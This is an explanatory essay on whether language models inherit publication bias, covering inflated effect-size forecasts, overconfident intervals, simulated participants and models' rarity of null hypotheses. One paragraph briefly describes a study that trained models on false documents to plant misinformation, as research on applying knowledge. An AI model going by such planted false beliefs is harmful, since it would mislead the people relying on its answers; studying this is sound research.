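Several writers assume that publication bias affects language models too. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the distortions in scientific training data, and *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a literature short of failed experiments "under-teaches falsification". Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, goes further and hypothesizes that models inherit "a distorted model of science in which most experiments succeed". He proposes to test this by asking models to guess the hidden outcomes of several hundred completed clinical trials.

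The formula gives good reason to think that a base model completing an abstract will tend to report a positive result. The argument is weaker for questions about a planned trial, because a model could in principle treat these differently from abstracts. Its answer depends largely on what the prompt resembles. A description of a trial's drug, patients and design reads like the methods section of a paper, and in the corpus a methods section usually comes with a publishable result.

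### Citation, press coverage and repetition

So far each published study has counted once. In a corpus, a study counts in proportion to the text about it. If m(y) is the average amount of text that a published study with result y generates, the share of text describing result y is proportional to

p(y | x) s(y) m(y)

Suppose each positive study in the example produces three times as much text as each null one, a ratio invented for illustration. The 270 positive studies then produce as much text as 810 null studies would. Since there are only 140 null studies, 85% of the text describes a positive result. A model may partly learn that ten articles describe the same trial, but the training loss is averaged over tokens and doesn't account for how many separate studies the text covers.

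Abstracts can add to the skew by leaving out null results that the papers themselves report. If half of the 140 published null studies had abstracts that led with a secondary positive finding and omitted the main result, someone reading only the abstracts would count 340 positive studies out of 410, or 83%.

Citations are the easiest form of repetition to measure. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the replication results were published. Only 12% of the later citations examined for the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

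This comparison suggests that, among positive findings, the less reliable ones may appear more often in the corpus. It doesn't show that positive findings get more citations than null ones, because nearly all the original papers reported positive results.

The result Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reported in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* has not held up well. A 2024 post with the same title on a Columbia University statistics blog objects to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one replication reached p ≤ 0.05. A commenter adds that replicators may prefer famous studies and studies they already doubt, which could create the association by itself. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy partly anticipated this and chose their three replication projects because each had objective rules for selecting papers. But Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide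 investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, found no relation between a paper's citations and its replicability across 14,126 papers. Their sample is far larger, although they estimated replicability with a machine-learning model instead of repeating the studies.

The blog post also criticizes the press release for saying that papers that can't be replicated "are cited 153 times more", when the figure is a difference of 153 citations, not a multiple. *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* (2021), an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, has the same error, saying that such papers were cited "over 150 times more often". A crawler collects the mistaken versions along with the original.

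A failed replication seems to reduce a paper's citations only modestly, if at all. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication and estimated an average decline of 14%, which grew with time. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, compared replicated economics papers with unreplicated ones that had similar citation histories, and found no penalty for a negative replication. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at critical comments in the *American Economic Review* and found that other researchers barely cite them and go on citing the original papers as before. None of these studies could assign failed replications at random, but even the largest estimated decline leaves 86% of the expected citations in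 place. Any decline also affects only later writing, so the older citations stay in the corpus.

Newspapers also report science selectively. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies covered by the press with later meta-analyses. The meta-analyses agreed with 48.7% of them, and with only 34.0% of the 53 that were the first on their question. In psychology, Wu and colleagues estimated that papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate. Striking results plausibly attract journalists and are also more often flukes, so these patterns could arise even if journalists never exaggerated.

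There is some direct evidence that repetition in training data affects a model's output. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) replaced the in-text citations in 166 machine-learning papers, covering 3,066 references, with anonymous markers and asked models to suggest the missing references from memory. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions were real papers. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the original references. The gap remained after controlling for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same pattern. When GPT-4 invented a paper, the correct reference tended to be less cited.

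This fits the idea that models recall best what appeared most often in their training data. But it concerns which papers a model names, and a model could name a famous paper while rating its conclusion as unlikely.

### Text that describes the bias

The corpus also contains a good deal of writing that counters the bias toward positive results, including replication reports, meta-analyses, trial registries, and two decades of articles on the replication crisis. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, for example, mentions that effects in earlier replication projects were on average about half as large as in the original studies, and lists the underreporting of negative results among the popular explanations. A model trained on that passage could state the problem and even give a rough correction factor.

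The corpus often lacks a correction for a particular finding. Researchers replicate only about 1% of studies in psychology and 0.1% in economics, so for most claims the corpus contains the original study but no replication. A trial registry lists studies before their results exist, so it can show that a trial took place even if no paper followed, but not what the trial found if nobody posted the results.

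Meta-analyses can inherit the skew of the studies they combine. Social priming is the idea that subtle cues, such as words in a puzzle, change how people behave. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) re-examines a 2023 meta-analysis of this literature, in which older papers reported moderate effects and newer preregistered studies found no evidence of any. The meta-analysis reported an average effect of d = 0.27 after correcting for publication bias, but its abstract highlighted the uncorrected 0.37. The reanalysis calls the 0.37 figure misleading and concludes that the data reveal very little about any specific priming method. A corpus with only the abstract contains the less reliable average.

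*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can still tell sound findings from unsound ones. Four models played the participants in 14 behavioural studies, nine of which had replicated, and the simulated answers were checked for whether they supported the original finding. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of relevant cases that a method finds with the share of the cases it flags that are relevant. If a successful replication counts as the relevant case, a program that answered "replicates" all 14 times would score 78%, slightly higher than the best model.

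### Why a model may not apply what it has read

A model that can explain publication bias well when asked may still give 66% for the next study, partly because of its training objective. In an essay on the replication crisis, the best next token may well express doubt. In the results section of a paper, the best prediction follows the published frequencies, and a model that discounted them would receive the higher penalty of 0.91. Pretraining thus rewards a model for describing the bias in one kind of text and reproducing it in another. Which behavior appears in a forecast depends on the prompt and on post-training.

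Experiments on other subjects also show that models can state information correctly when asked but fail to use it in decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), eight models trained heavily on false documents gave the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game where the choice depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The false documents therefore had a limited effect on the models' choices, and training on accurate information could have a similarly limited benefit. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified what a character in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered questions that required using this information only 27.5% of the time. Other models and tasks showed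 smaller gaps.

Reminding the model may help somewhat. Evans (2025), in *Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding*, traced most errors in a patent-sorting task to knowledge the models had but failed to use. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language test, put the necessary facts in the prompt. This brought all but one model's accuracy to between 83.3% and 100% on questions that required moderate application. On the most demanding questions, accuracy stayed between 62.7% and 94.3%, and explaining how to apply the facts added another 2.9 to 15.3 points. By analogy, a reminder about publication bias might help less than an explanation of how to adjust the estimate, but none of these experiments involved forecasting a study's results.

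A forecaster willing to correct for publication bias would also need to know how far to adjust. If 66% of published studies are positive, the share among all studies conducted is 49% when positive studies are twice as likely to be published as negative ones, 30% when they are 4.5 times as likely, and 7% when they are 26 times as likely. General writing about the replication crisis seldom gives this ratio for the field in question. A model that applied the same large discount everywhere would underrate large trials and registered reports, whose published results need little correction.

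## Whether models expect effects that are too large

The simplest way to get a model's expected effect size is to prompt it for a best guess with a 95% interval. For the antidepressant trial, the output might be 2.8 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.4.

Statisticians who want to use the model's answer in an analysis ask for the parameters of a prior distribution, here a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8. AutoElicit, a method that Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi introduced in 2024, asks the model for these parameters in many different phrasings and combines the replies into one prior.

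A researcher can also work backwards from a model's prediction after it reads some data in the prompt to estimate what it expected beforehand. Suppose the model reads that a trial with 100 patients per group found a benefit of 1.2 points, and then estimates the drug's true benefit at about 2.3. If the model follows Bayes' rule and its prior has a standard deviation of 0.8, it gives a trial of that size a third of the weight. It must then have started from about 2.8, since ⅔ × 2.8 + ⅓ × 1.2 = 2.3. The calculation fails if the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models follow the rule on average over many orderings of the same data, but not for any particular ordering.

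The fourth method is simulation. The researcher has the model simulate one participant after another, some on the drug and some on placebo, then calculates the effect by comparing the two groups as if they were people, rather than asking the model how large it is.

A newer technique uses a language model's internal activity instead of its written answer. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Auto-Regression*, Piskorz et al. (2026) trained small statistical models, called probes, to predict the mean, median and quantiles of the model's numerical answers from that activity. The probes recovered useful information about the model's uncertainty as well as its central estimate.

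These methods can disagree. AutoElicit, for example, found differences between the priors a model states and those implied by its in-context predictions. A request for a prior resembles a statistics tutorial, while a prompt to answer as a 45-year-old patient resembles a questionnaire. A finding that a model "expects" large effects therefore applies only to the method used to obtain it.

### How far to trust a stated interval

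Hobor and colleagues tested the direct method on eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wrote 400 questions from four datasets on personality, American health, health in other countries, and jobs and pay. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models had to give a value and a 95% interval. The researchers calculated the correct answers from raw data, so a model couldn't answer by recalling a published figure.

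The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%. More reasoning made the intervals somewhat wider, but the share that contained the true value did not get measurably closer to 95%.

If a model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, intervals with 44% coverage would have to be 3.4 times as wide to cover the answer 95% of the time, and intervals with 9% coverage would have to be 17 times as wide. Some of the shortfall may come from the wording of the example question, which asks for a "95% confidence interval". In scientific writing, that phrase usually describes the sampling error of a survey, which is small when thousands of people respond. A model could give a sensible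 interval for sampling error without including its own uncertainty about the answer.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough numerical estimate from general knowledge. The models' 99% confidence intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time on average. The researchers propose that models behave as if they sampled only from the middle of the distribution they have inferred.

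A narrow interval can do as much harm as a wrong central estimate once data arrive. The forecaster who expected 2.8 points, give or take 0.8, moved to 2.3 after a trial that found 1.2. Had the uncertainty been 0.4, the forecaster would have moved only to 2.6.

Conformal prediction can correct the width of a model's intervals. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, divided the model's error by the width of its interval. They then found the value that about 95% of these ratios fell below, and used it to rescale the intervals on the remaining questions. If that value were 1.5, the antidepressant interval of 1.2 to 4.4, which is 3.2 points wide, would become 2.8 ± 4.8. Coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. But the method doesn't change the central estimate, so a model that predicts 2.8 points when the true effect is 2.0 still predicts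 2.8.

None of the 400 questions concerned a treatment effect, and not all of the errors were overestimates. On the American health questions, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Inflated treatment effects evidently need a more specific explanation than a general tendency toward large numbers.

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) examined the method of asking a model for a prior's parameters. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite descriptions of datasets, such as house sales with eight features of each house, and asked for the mean and standard deviation of each feature's effect on the outcome. The 95% intervals implied by the answers covered from 10% to 100% of the true values, depending on the dataset.

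The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, and the models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and the two companies' models. An analyst who treated the answers as 20 independent opinions would combine twenty answers of 2.8 ± 0.8 into 2.8 ± 0.18, because the uncertainty would shrink with the square root of the number of answers. The true benefit of 2 points would then lie more than four standard deviations away. By repeating a question, you can measure how much a model's answers vary, but you can't detect an error that all the answers share, as they would if the model had learned a skew from the literature.

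### GPT-4's forecasts of 70 survey experiments

The most direct evidence on treatment effects comes from a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer. They built an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of simulated experiments by Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), traces the archive to an initiative of the National Science Foundation, which also supports TESS.

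Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate responses to experiments. They gave it a description of a hypothetical respondent, the message or scenario from one condition of the experiment, and the survey question, and it estimated how that person would answer. They repeated this for respondents who together resembled the American population, and took the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

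The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper that preceded the *Nature* article, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data, which means that GPT-4 was not just reproducing results it had been trained on. Predictions from well-known open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also correlated strongly with the real effects.

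However, GPT-4's predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, puts the factor at around two.

Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be twice as large, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, though every prediction is double the true effect. A campaign could still use these predictions to pick the best message, but a researcher who relied on predictions like these to choose a sample size would recruit too few people. With about 64 people per group, a study has 80% power if d is 0.5, as predicted, but only about 29% power if the true d is 0.25.

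Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. If the interventions in a megastudy all aim at the same outcome, their effects may differ little and so be hard to rank, which could partly explain the lower correlations.

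### How much to shrink a forecast

If predictions run at twice the real effects, the obvious correction is to halve them:

corrected forecast = k × model's forecast, with k ≈ 0.5

This is shrinkage, and it turns the predictions of 2, 4 and 8 points into 1, 2 and 4. More generally, a researcher can plot real effects against predicted ones for a set of past experiments and use the slope of the best-fitting line as k. That slope is

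k = r × (standard deviation of real effects / standard deviation of predicted effects)

where r is the correlation between them.

The formula shows that predictions can need shrinkage even when the forecaster has no bias toward large effects. If a model's predictions equal the true effects plus random error, the errors average out to zero, but the largest predictions tend to be those with upward errors. For such a model, k equals r². With the working paper's correlation of 0.85, k would be 0.72, so random error alone would make the predictions look about 1.4 times too large. Comparing the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real effects, a simpler measure, would make them look 1.2 times too large. Both figures are well below two, so most of GPT-4's overestimate must have another cause.

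The shrinkage factor was estimated from 70 experiments that tested text and survey questions on American adults, and it may not suit a drug trial, a field experiment in Kenya, or a newer model. In SCORE's replications, published effects shrank by different amounts in different disciplines, which suggests that the right factor also varies by field. Multiplication also can't correct a prediction to zero, so if an intervention does nothing and the model predicts 4 points, halving still leaves a prediction of 2 points.

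Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging helps when two forecasters make different mistakes. If their errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of (1 + ρ)/2 times the original. Averaging therefore removes 35% of the variance at ρ = 0.3, but only 2.5% at ρ = 0.95, a typical value for the models that Zou and Liu compared. Those models weren't estimating treatment effects, but the arithmetic suggests why a second model may be a poor substitute for a human forecaster.

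### Larger effects than in the published originals

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran simulations on a larger scale and compared the results with published papers. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 took the place of the participants in 156 psychology and management experiments in which people read about an invented situation and say how they would react. The experiments came from five leading journals, and the team ran nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 of interactions, according to *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, a Tsinghua University feature on the project.

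A main effect is the influence of one factor, such as whether a manager apologises. An interaction occurs when that influence depends on another factor, such as whether the manager is new. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, depending on the model. An effect counted as reproduced if it was significant and in the original direction. The models reproduced a markedly smaller share of effects in studies about race, gender and ethics.

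Cui and colleagues also found that the simulated effects were roughly two to three times as large as the human ones, measured in Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation. When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

A significant simulated result is weak evidence that people would show an effect, because the simulations also produced significant results for many human null results. Even if they had reproduced every significant human effect, significant results would have been at most about 1.5 times as common for those effects as for the null results (100% against 68%). The direction of a simulated effect is more informative, because a model choosing directions at random would get only half of them right.

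Publication bias alone cannot explain the results of this comparison. A model that had perfectly learned the inflated effects in journals would simulate effects of the same size, but Cui and colleagues found simulated effects two to three times larger than the published ones. Something besides learning from the literature must have added at least part of the excess, and it could have inflated GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study too.

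### When simulated participants are too alike

The most likely source of the extra inflation in Cui and colleagues' results is a lack of variety among simulated participants. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) described this problem in GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. Cui and colleagues also found that their models sometimes gave identical answers across repeated runs, so they added instructions to simulate a more diverse population.

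If participants vary too little, Cohen's d goes up even when the difference between the groups is exactly right, because the standard deviation is its denominator. The antidepressant's true d is 2/8, or 0.25. Suppose a model simulates the trial and gets the 2-point benefit right, but with scores that vary half as much:

d = 2 / 4 = 0.50

Halving the standard deviation doubles d. It also makes significance much easier to reach, because the test compares the difference with the variation around it:

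| Standard deviation of scores | Benefit in points | d | Chance of p ≤ 0.05 with 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (real patients) | 2 | 0.25 | 42% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | over 99% |

If the simulated differences between groups were all correct, lower variation would have to account for the whole of Cui and colleagues' result. For a human effect of d = 0.5, doubling Fisher's z gives a d of about 1.03, and tripling it gives about 1.6. The simulated standard deviation would then have to be between 31% and 49% of the human one, which is plausible for models that sometimes repeat the same answer on every run.

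Low variation in the simulated data could also explain many of the surprising significant results. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the simulated data had narrower confidence intervals and may have been less noisy. Suppose most of the human null results came from real but small effects, with a true d of 0.19. A human study with 100 people per group would detect such an effect 27% of the time. A simulation with the correct difference and half the standard deviation would detect it 77% of the time, which is in the middle of the range Cui and colleagues observed. On this account, the simulations correctly detected real effects that the human studies missed.

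But if the true effect is exactly zero and the model's two simulated groups have the same underlying average, a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, however little the answers vary. For significance rates to be near 80%, either nearly all the human studies with null results must have missed real effects, or the models must have introduced differences that people don't show. Those differences could be small, because when answers hardly vary, a consistent gap of a fraction of a point is enough for significance.

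Li Ning, who led the Tsinghua team, thinks models get both parts of the effect-size fraction wrong. He says in the university's feature that human participants are distracted, while a model stays essentially the same from call to call, which yields "bigger between-group differences and smaller within-group differences".

Inattention matters because it shrinks the difference between the treatment and control groups. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 6 points among people who read it properly, but half the respondents skim it and don't react. The average effect in the human sample is 3 points. A simulation in which every respondent reads the message would predict 6 points, even if the model knew exactly how attentive people respond and its training data had no publication bias.

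A researcher can avoid the variance problem by comparing raw differences, such as points on the depression scale, or by dividing the simulated difference by the standard deviation of real participants' answers. Neither step removes the effect of perfect attention. Ashokkumar and colleagues derived their predictions from differences between simulated answers, so low variation would inflate those predictions only where they used the simulated standard deviation in the calculation. Perfect attention could inflate them in any case.

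A third possible explanation for the *Nature* result is that language models learned exaggerated effect sizes from the literature. In SCORE, the median original correlation was 2.5 times the median in the replications, so a model that expected typical published effects could easily overestimate unselected ones by a factor of two. That would match the *Nature* result, but the match is weak support because a simple assumption about attention yields the same factor.

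### What a matching effect can establish

Because simulated and real effects correlate well, some researchers treat them as interchangeable once a model has passed a test on known experiments. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic validation. They argue that even under optimistic conditions, it can't guarantee that the model is free of systematic bias in the next experiment, where researchers have no human data for comparison.

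Accuracy on individual answers gives even less assurance that a model will predict the right effect size. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used long interviews to build simulations of 1,000 real people and predict their answers to a well-known American survey. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. But an experimental effect is a small difference between two averages. Suppose the real averages are 61 in the control group and 64 in the treatment group, and a model predicts 60 and 66. Each prediction is within two points of the truth, but the predicted effect is 6 points instead of 3.

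Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses some human data from the experiment in question. In its simplest form, researchers simulate the experiment with many participants and also run it with a smaller number of people. They then simulate those same people, subtract the real estimate from the simulated one to find the model's error, and subtract that error from the large simulation's estimate. If the large simulation predicts an effect of 6 points and the model's estimate for the human sample is 3 points too high, the corrected estimate is 3 points. The correction doesn't depend on why the model overestimates, so it works equally well for publication bias, inattention or anything else that shifts the estimate. However, each experiment needs its own human sample, and the gain in precision may be modest when people's behaviour varies a lot.

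Bickley cites a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that AI can create "illusions of understanding", in which a useful output leads people to overestimate what they know. For effect sizes, the risk is that people will trust a model's predicted magnitudes because it ranked the interventions correctly.

### Direct forecasts and newer models

A model that forecasts an effect directly, without simulating participants, avoids the problem of simulated variance. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effect sizes was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts. GPT-4's success at ranking effects therefore does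 not depend on simulation. The correlation does not show whether GPT-4's direct forecasts are too large, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

Another test covers only the direction of effects. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project that extracted 319 published field experiments in economics and social science and had GPT-4 choose the outcome of each. GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and studies outside Western countries. Because all the experiments were published, a model that had learned a publication bias in favour of certain outcomes would lose little accuracy on this test.

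Zou and Liu asked more recent models directly for the size of effects, expressed as regression coefficients, which measure how much an outcome changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. To rule out memorization, they collected 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City in May and June 2026, after Gemini's training data ended. With 20 sales to learn from, a statistical analysis that started from Gemini's prior had 5.8% less error in predicting prices than the best standard method. The advantage disappeared by 100 sales.

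Zou and Liu also wrote three problems based on known formulas from physics and economics, such as the loss of pressure in a pipe, without giving the formula in the prompt. The correct coefficients followed from the formula and the ranges of values they chose, so they appeared in no training text. Gemini gave every relevant factor the right sign and every irrelevant one a coefficient of exactly zero, but it got the magnitudes wrong. The model therefore could not reliably work out how large an effect was in a setting where no journal had filtered the results.

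On the other datasets, Zou and Liu traced much of the error to the models' tendency to report how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome on its own, when the question was about its effect with the other features held fixed. Larger houses have more rooms, for example, so the number of rooms predicts the price partly because it reflects floor area. Suppose each of these two features raises the price by 0.3 standard deviations with the other held fixed, and their correlation is 0.6. Looked at alone, each would appear to raise the price by 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 standard deviations, or 1.6 times its separate effect. Much of the scientific and popular writing in a corpus reports associations of this kind, so a model could learn to expect effects that are too large even if every result had been published.

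## Whether models expect too few null results

Models might also overestimate how often studies find any effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, studied this indirectly by counting how often models propose that an effect is absent. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2024 onwards. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They left out the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing because its papers are a standard part of training corpora, so a model could have repeated an author's hypothesis from memory.

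OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's research question, background facts and hypotheses. A filter discarded any background that closely resembled the hypotheses. Twenty-six models from eight companies then received the question and the remaining background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had.

Bao and colleagues counted only substantive nulls, in which the researcher predicts that an effect, relationship or difference is absent. They did not count the statistical null hypothesis that comes with any p-value. In one example, the question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because partisan hostility rests on stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3's was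 that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

To find nulls at this scale, the team trained a text classifier on 1,000 null statements and 1,000 other statements, all written by o3-mini. It was 99.5% accurate in cross-validation. False alarms on model-written text must be very rare, because for several models the classifier flagged only one or two responses in 10,000. This matters because nulls occur in only about 1% of papers, so even a 0.5% error rate could distort the count. The classifier could still miss nulls with unusual wording.

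### How rarely models propose a null

Authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed one much less often. In a random sample of 10,000 papers, authors proposed nulls in 103. Six reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, proposed nulls for 1 to 5 papers each, averaging 2. The other twelve models in that comparison proposed them for 2 to 33 papers each, averaging 17. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest count.

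Bao and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help models propose nulls, but these counts don't support this. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 proposed 5, while its ordinary chat model V3 proposed 20. The counts stayed low when models received the paper's whole introduction, and even a research agent that could search the web proposed only one null. Results were almost the same in a further sample of 10,000 journal articles from 2026 without preprints, where the rate of nulls was about 1.0% for humans and at most 0.35% for any model.

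Models also rarely proposed nulls for the papers where authors had. In 90.6% of those cases, none of the 26 models proposed one. The questions did have some influence, though. When at least one model proposed a null, the authors had done so about 4% of the time, five times their usual rate. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives the share of all papers for which any model proposed a null:

0.094 × 0.008 / 0.04 = 0.019

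The whole panel produced a null hypothesis for about 1.9% of papers overall and 9.4% of the papers whose authors had proposed one. Models respond to whatever makes a question suit a null hypothesis, but only weakly.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. Two annotators checked 300 of them. One judged that 92% gave no hint of the direction of the authors' hypothesis, and the other put the figure at 82%. Most of the rest were questions like "how can we improve this treatment?", which suggest a positive answer. The authors also knew their preliminary results and sometimes their final ones, an advantage that no prompt can supply.

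### Proposing a null and expecting one

A model that seldom proposes a null hypothesis may still give null results a high enough probability. In the earlier antidepressant example, a well-calibrated forecaster could predict that the drug has a benefit every time and still give each trial a 58% chance of a null result, because the trials have only 42% power. Registered reports in psychology show a similar gap between hypotheses and results, since the data supported the first hypothesis in only 44% of them.

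The way models generate text widens this gap. Suppose a model initially gives null hypotheses a 1% probability. If its sampling settings or post-training favour likely text strongly enough to square the odds, the share of nulls it writes falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Counting the nulls it writes is therefore a poor way to estimate the initial probability.

The human rate of 0.8% is itself a product of selective reporting, so it is not a correct answer that models should match. Authors write preprints after they know their results, and some present a hypothesis they thought of afterwards as if they had held it from the start. Preprints avoid selection by journals, but researchers still decide which studies to write up, and the early TESS data showed how often they leave out null results. Bao and colleagues show that models propose even fewer null results than a literature that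 already has few. They suggest that publication bias in the training data is one cause, although their comparison of base models with post-trained ones gave mixed results.

In some simulated experiments, models produced significant effects for most of the results that were null in humans. These experiments come closer to testing what models expect, but much of the excess of significant effects could have arisen because the simulated participants varied too little.

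### Models as judges of ideas

A reviewer who rates every hypothesis as promising may also expect too few failures. Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable responses, which comprised 25,139 sets of ratings. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it.

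Three models then rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while the models scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any measure.

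Two of the models also rated the authors' own hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average novelty score of 6.20, compared with 7.30 for hypotheses from models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 4.36, compared with 6.67. The authors' hypotheses scored 2–4% higher on feasibility and probability, but that difference could be due to chance.

Models did better when they had to choose between two ideas. They agreed with the scientist on which was more likely to be true 60% or 61% of the time, about as often as independent conference reviewers agree with each other (61%). But their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning. The researchers also trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model on biologists' ratings and another on social scientists' ratings. Each version agreed with scientists in its own field 67% of the time about which idea was more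 likely to be true.

These results show that models are more lenient than scientists, but they don't show that the scientists are right. Nobody ran the experiments, so there are no outcomes to compare with either set of ratings. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which could have made them harsher.

### The trend across 39 million papers

If researchers take hypotheses from models, null findings might become rarer in the literature. Bao and colleagues looked for this in 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science published between 2010 and 2025. They ran their classifier on every sentence of each abstract and counted the abstracts with no null statement. Such abstracts made up an average of 74% in medicine and 77% in social science. Their share had been falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply in both fields, with a larger rise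 in medicine, where more papers use or study AI.

The timing is consistent with an effect of language models, but the analysis can't identify which papers were written with their help. Other changes after 2022 could have contributed, and a comparison of two fields is too small to separate AI use from other differences between them. An abstract that reports no test also counts as having no null statement, so a change in the mix of articles could change the figure. The null statements that the classifier does find may be predictions, findings or reporting conventions. Two annotators who read 100 of them agreed that all were null statements, but often disagreed on whether they were hypotheses or results.

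AI could also reduce null findings without discouraging anyone from proposing them. If it steers researchers towards topics with large datasets, their studies will have more power and miss fewer real effects. Bao and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that models delete null statements when they polish prose. They had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 preprint abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements did not change. But those abstracts came from a server that mostly hosts computing and mathematics, so they are a weak guide to medicine.

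The trend may also depend on the measure. Briggs and colleagues found that the share of political science abstracts reporting only null results barely changed between 2010 and 2024.

### Forecasts of biological experiments

To test whether models expect too few null results, researchers need to ask for probabilities and compare them with results that someone recorded whichever way they came out. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark that partly does this. EDB-Bio has 96,000 biological hypotheses of three kinds:

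- A drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- A line of cancer cells needs a particular gene in order to grow.
- A genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

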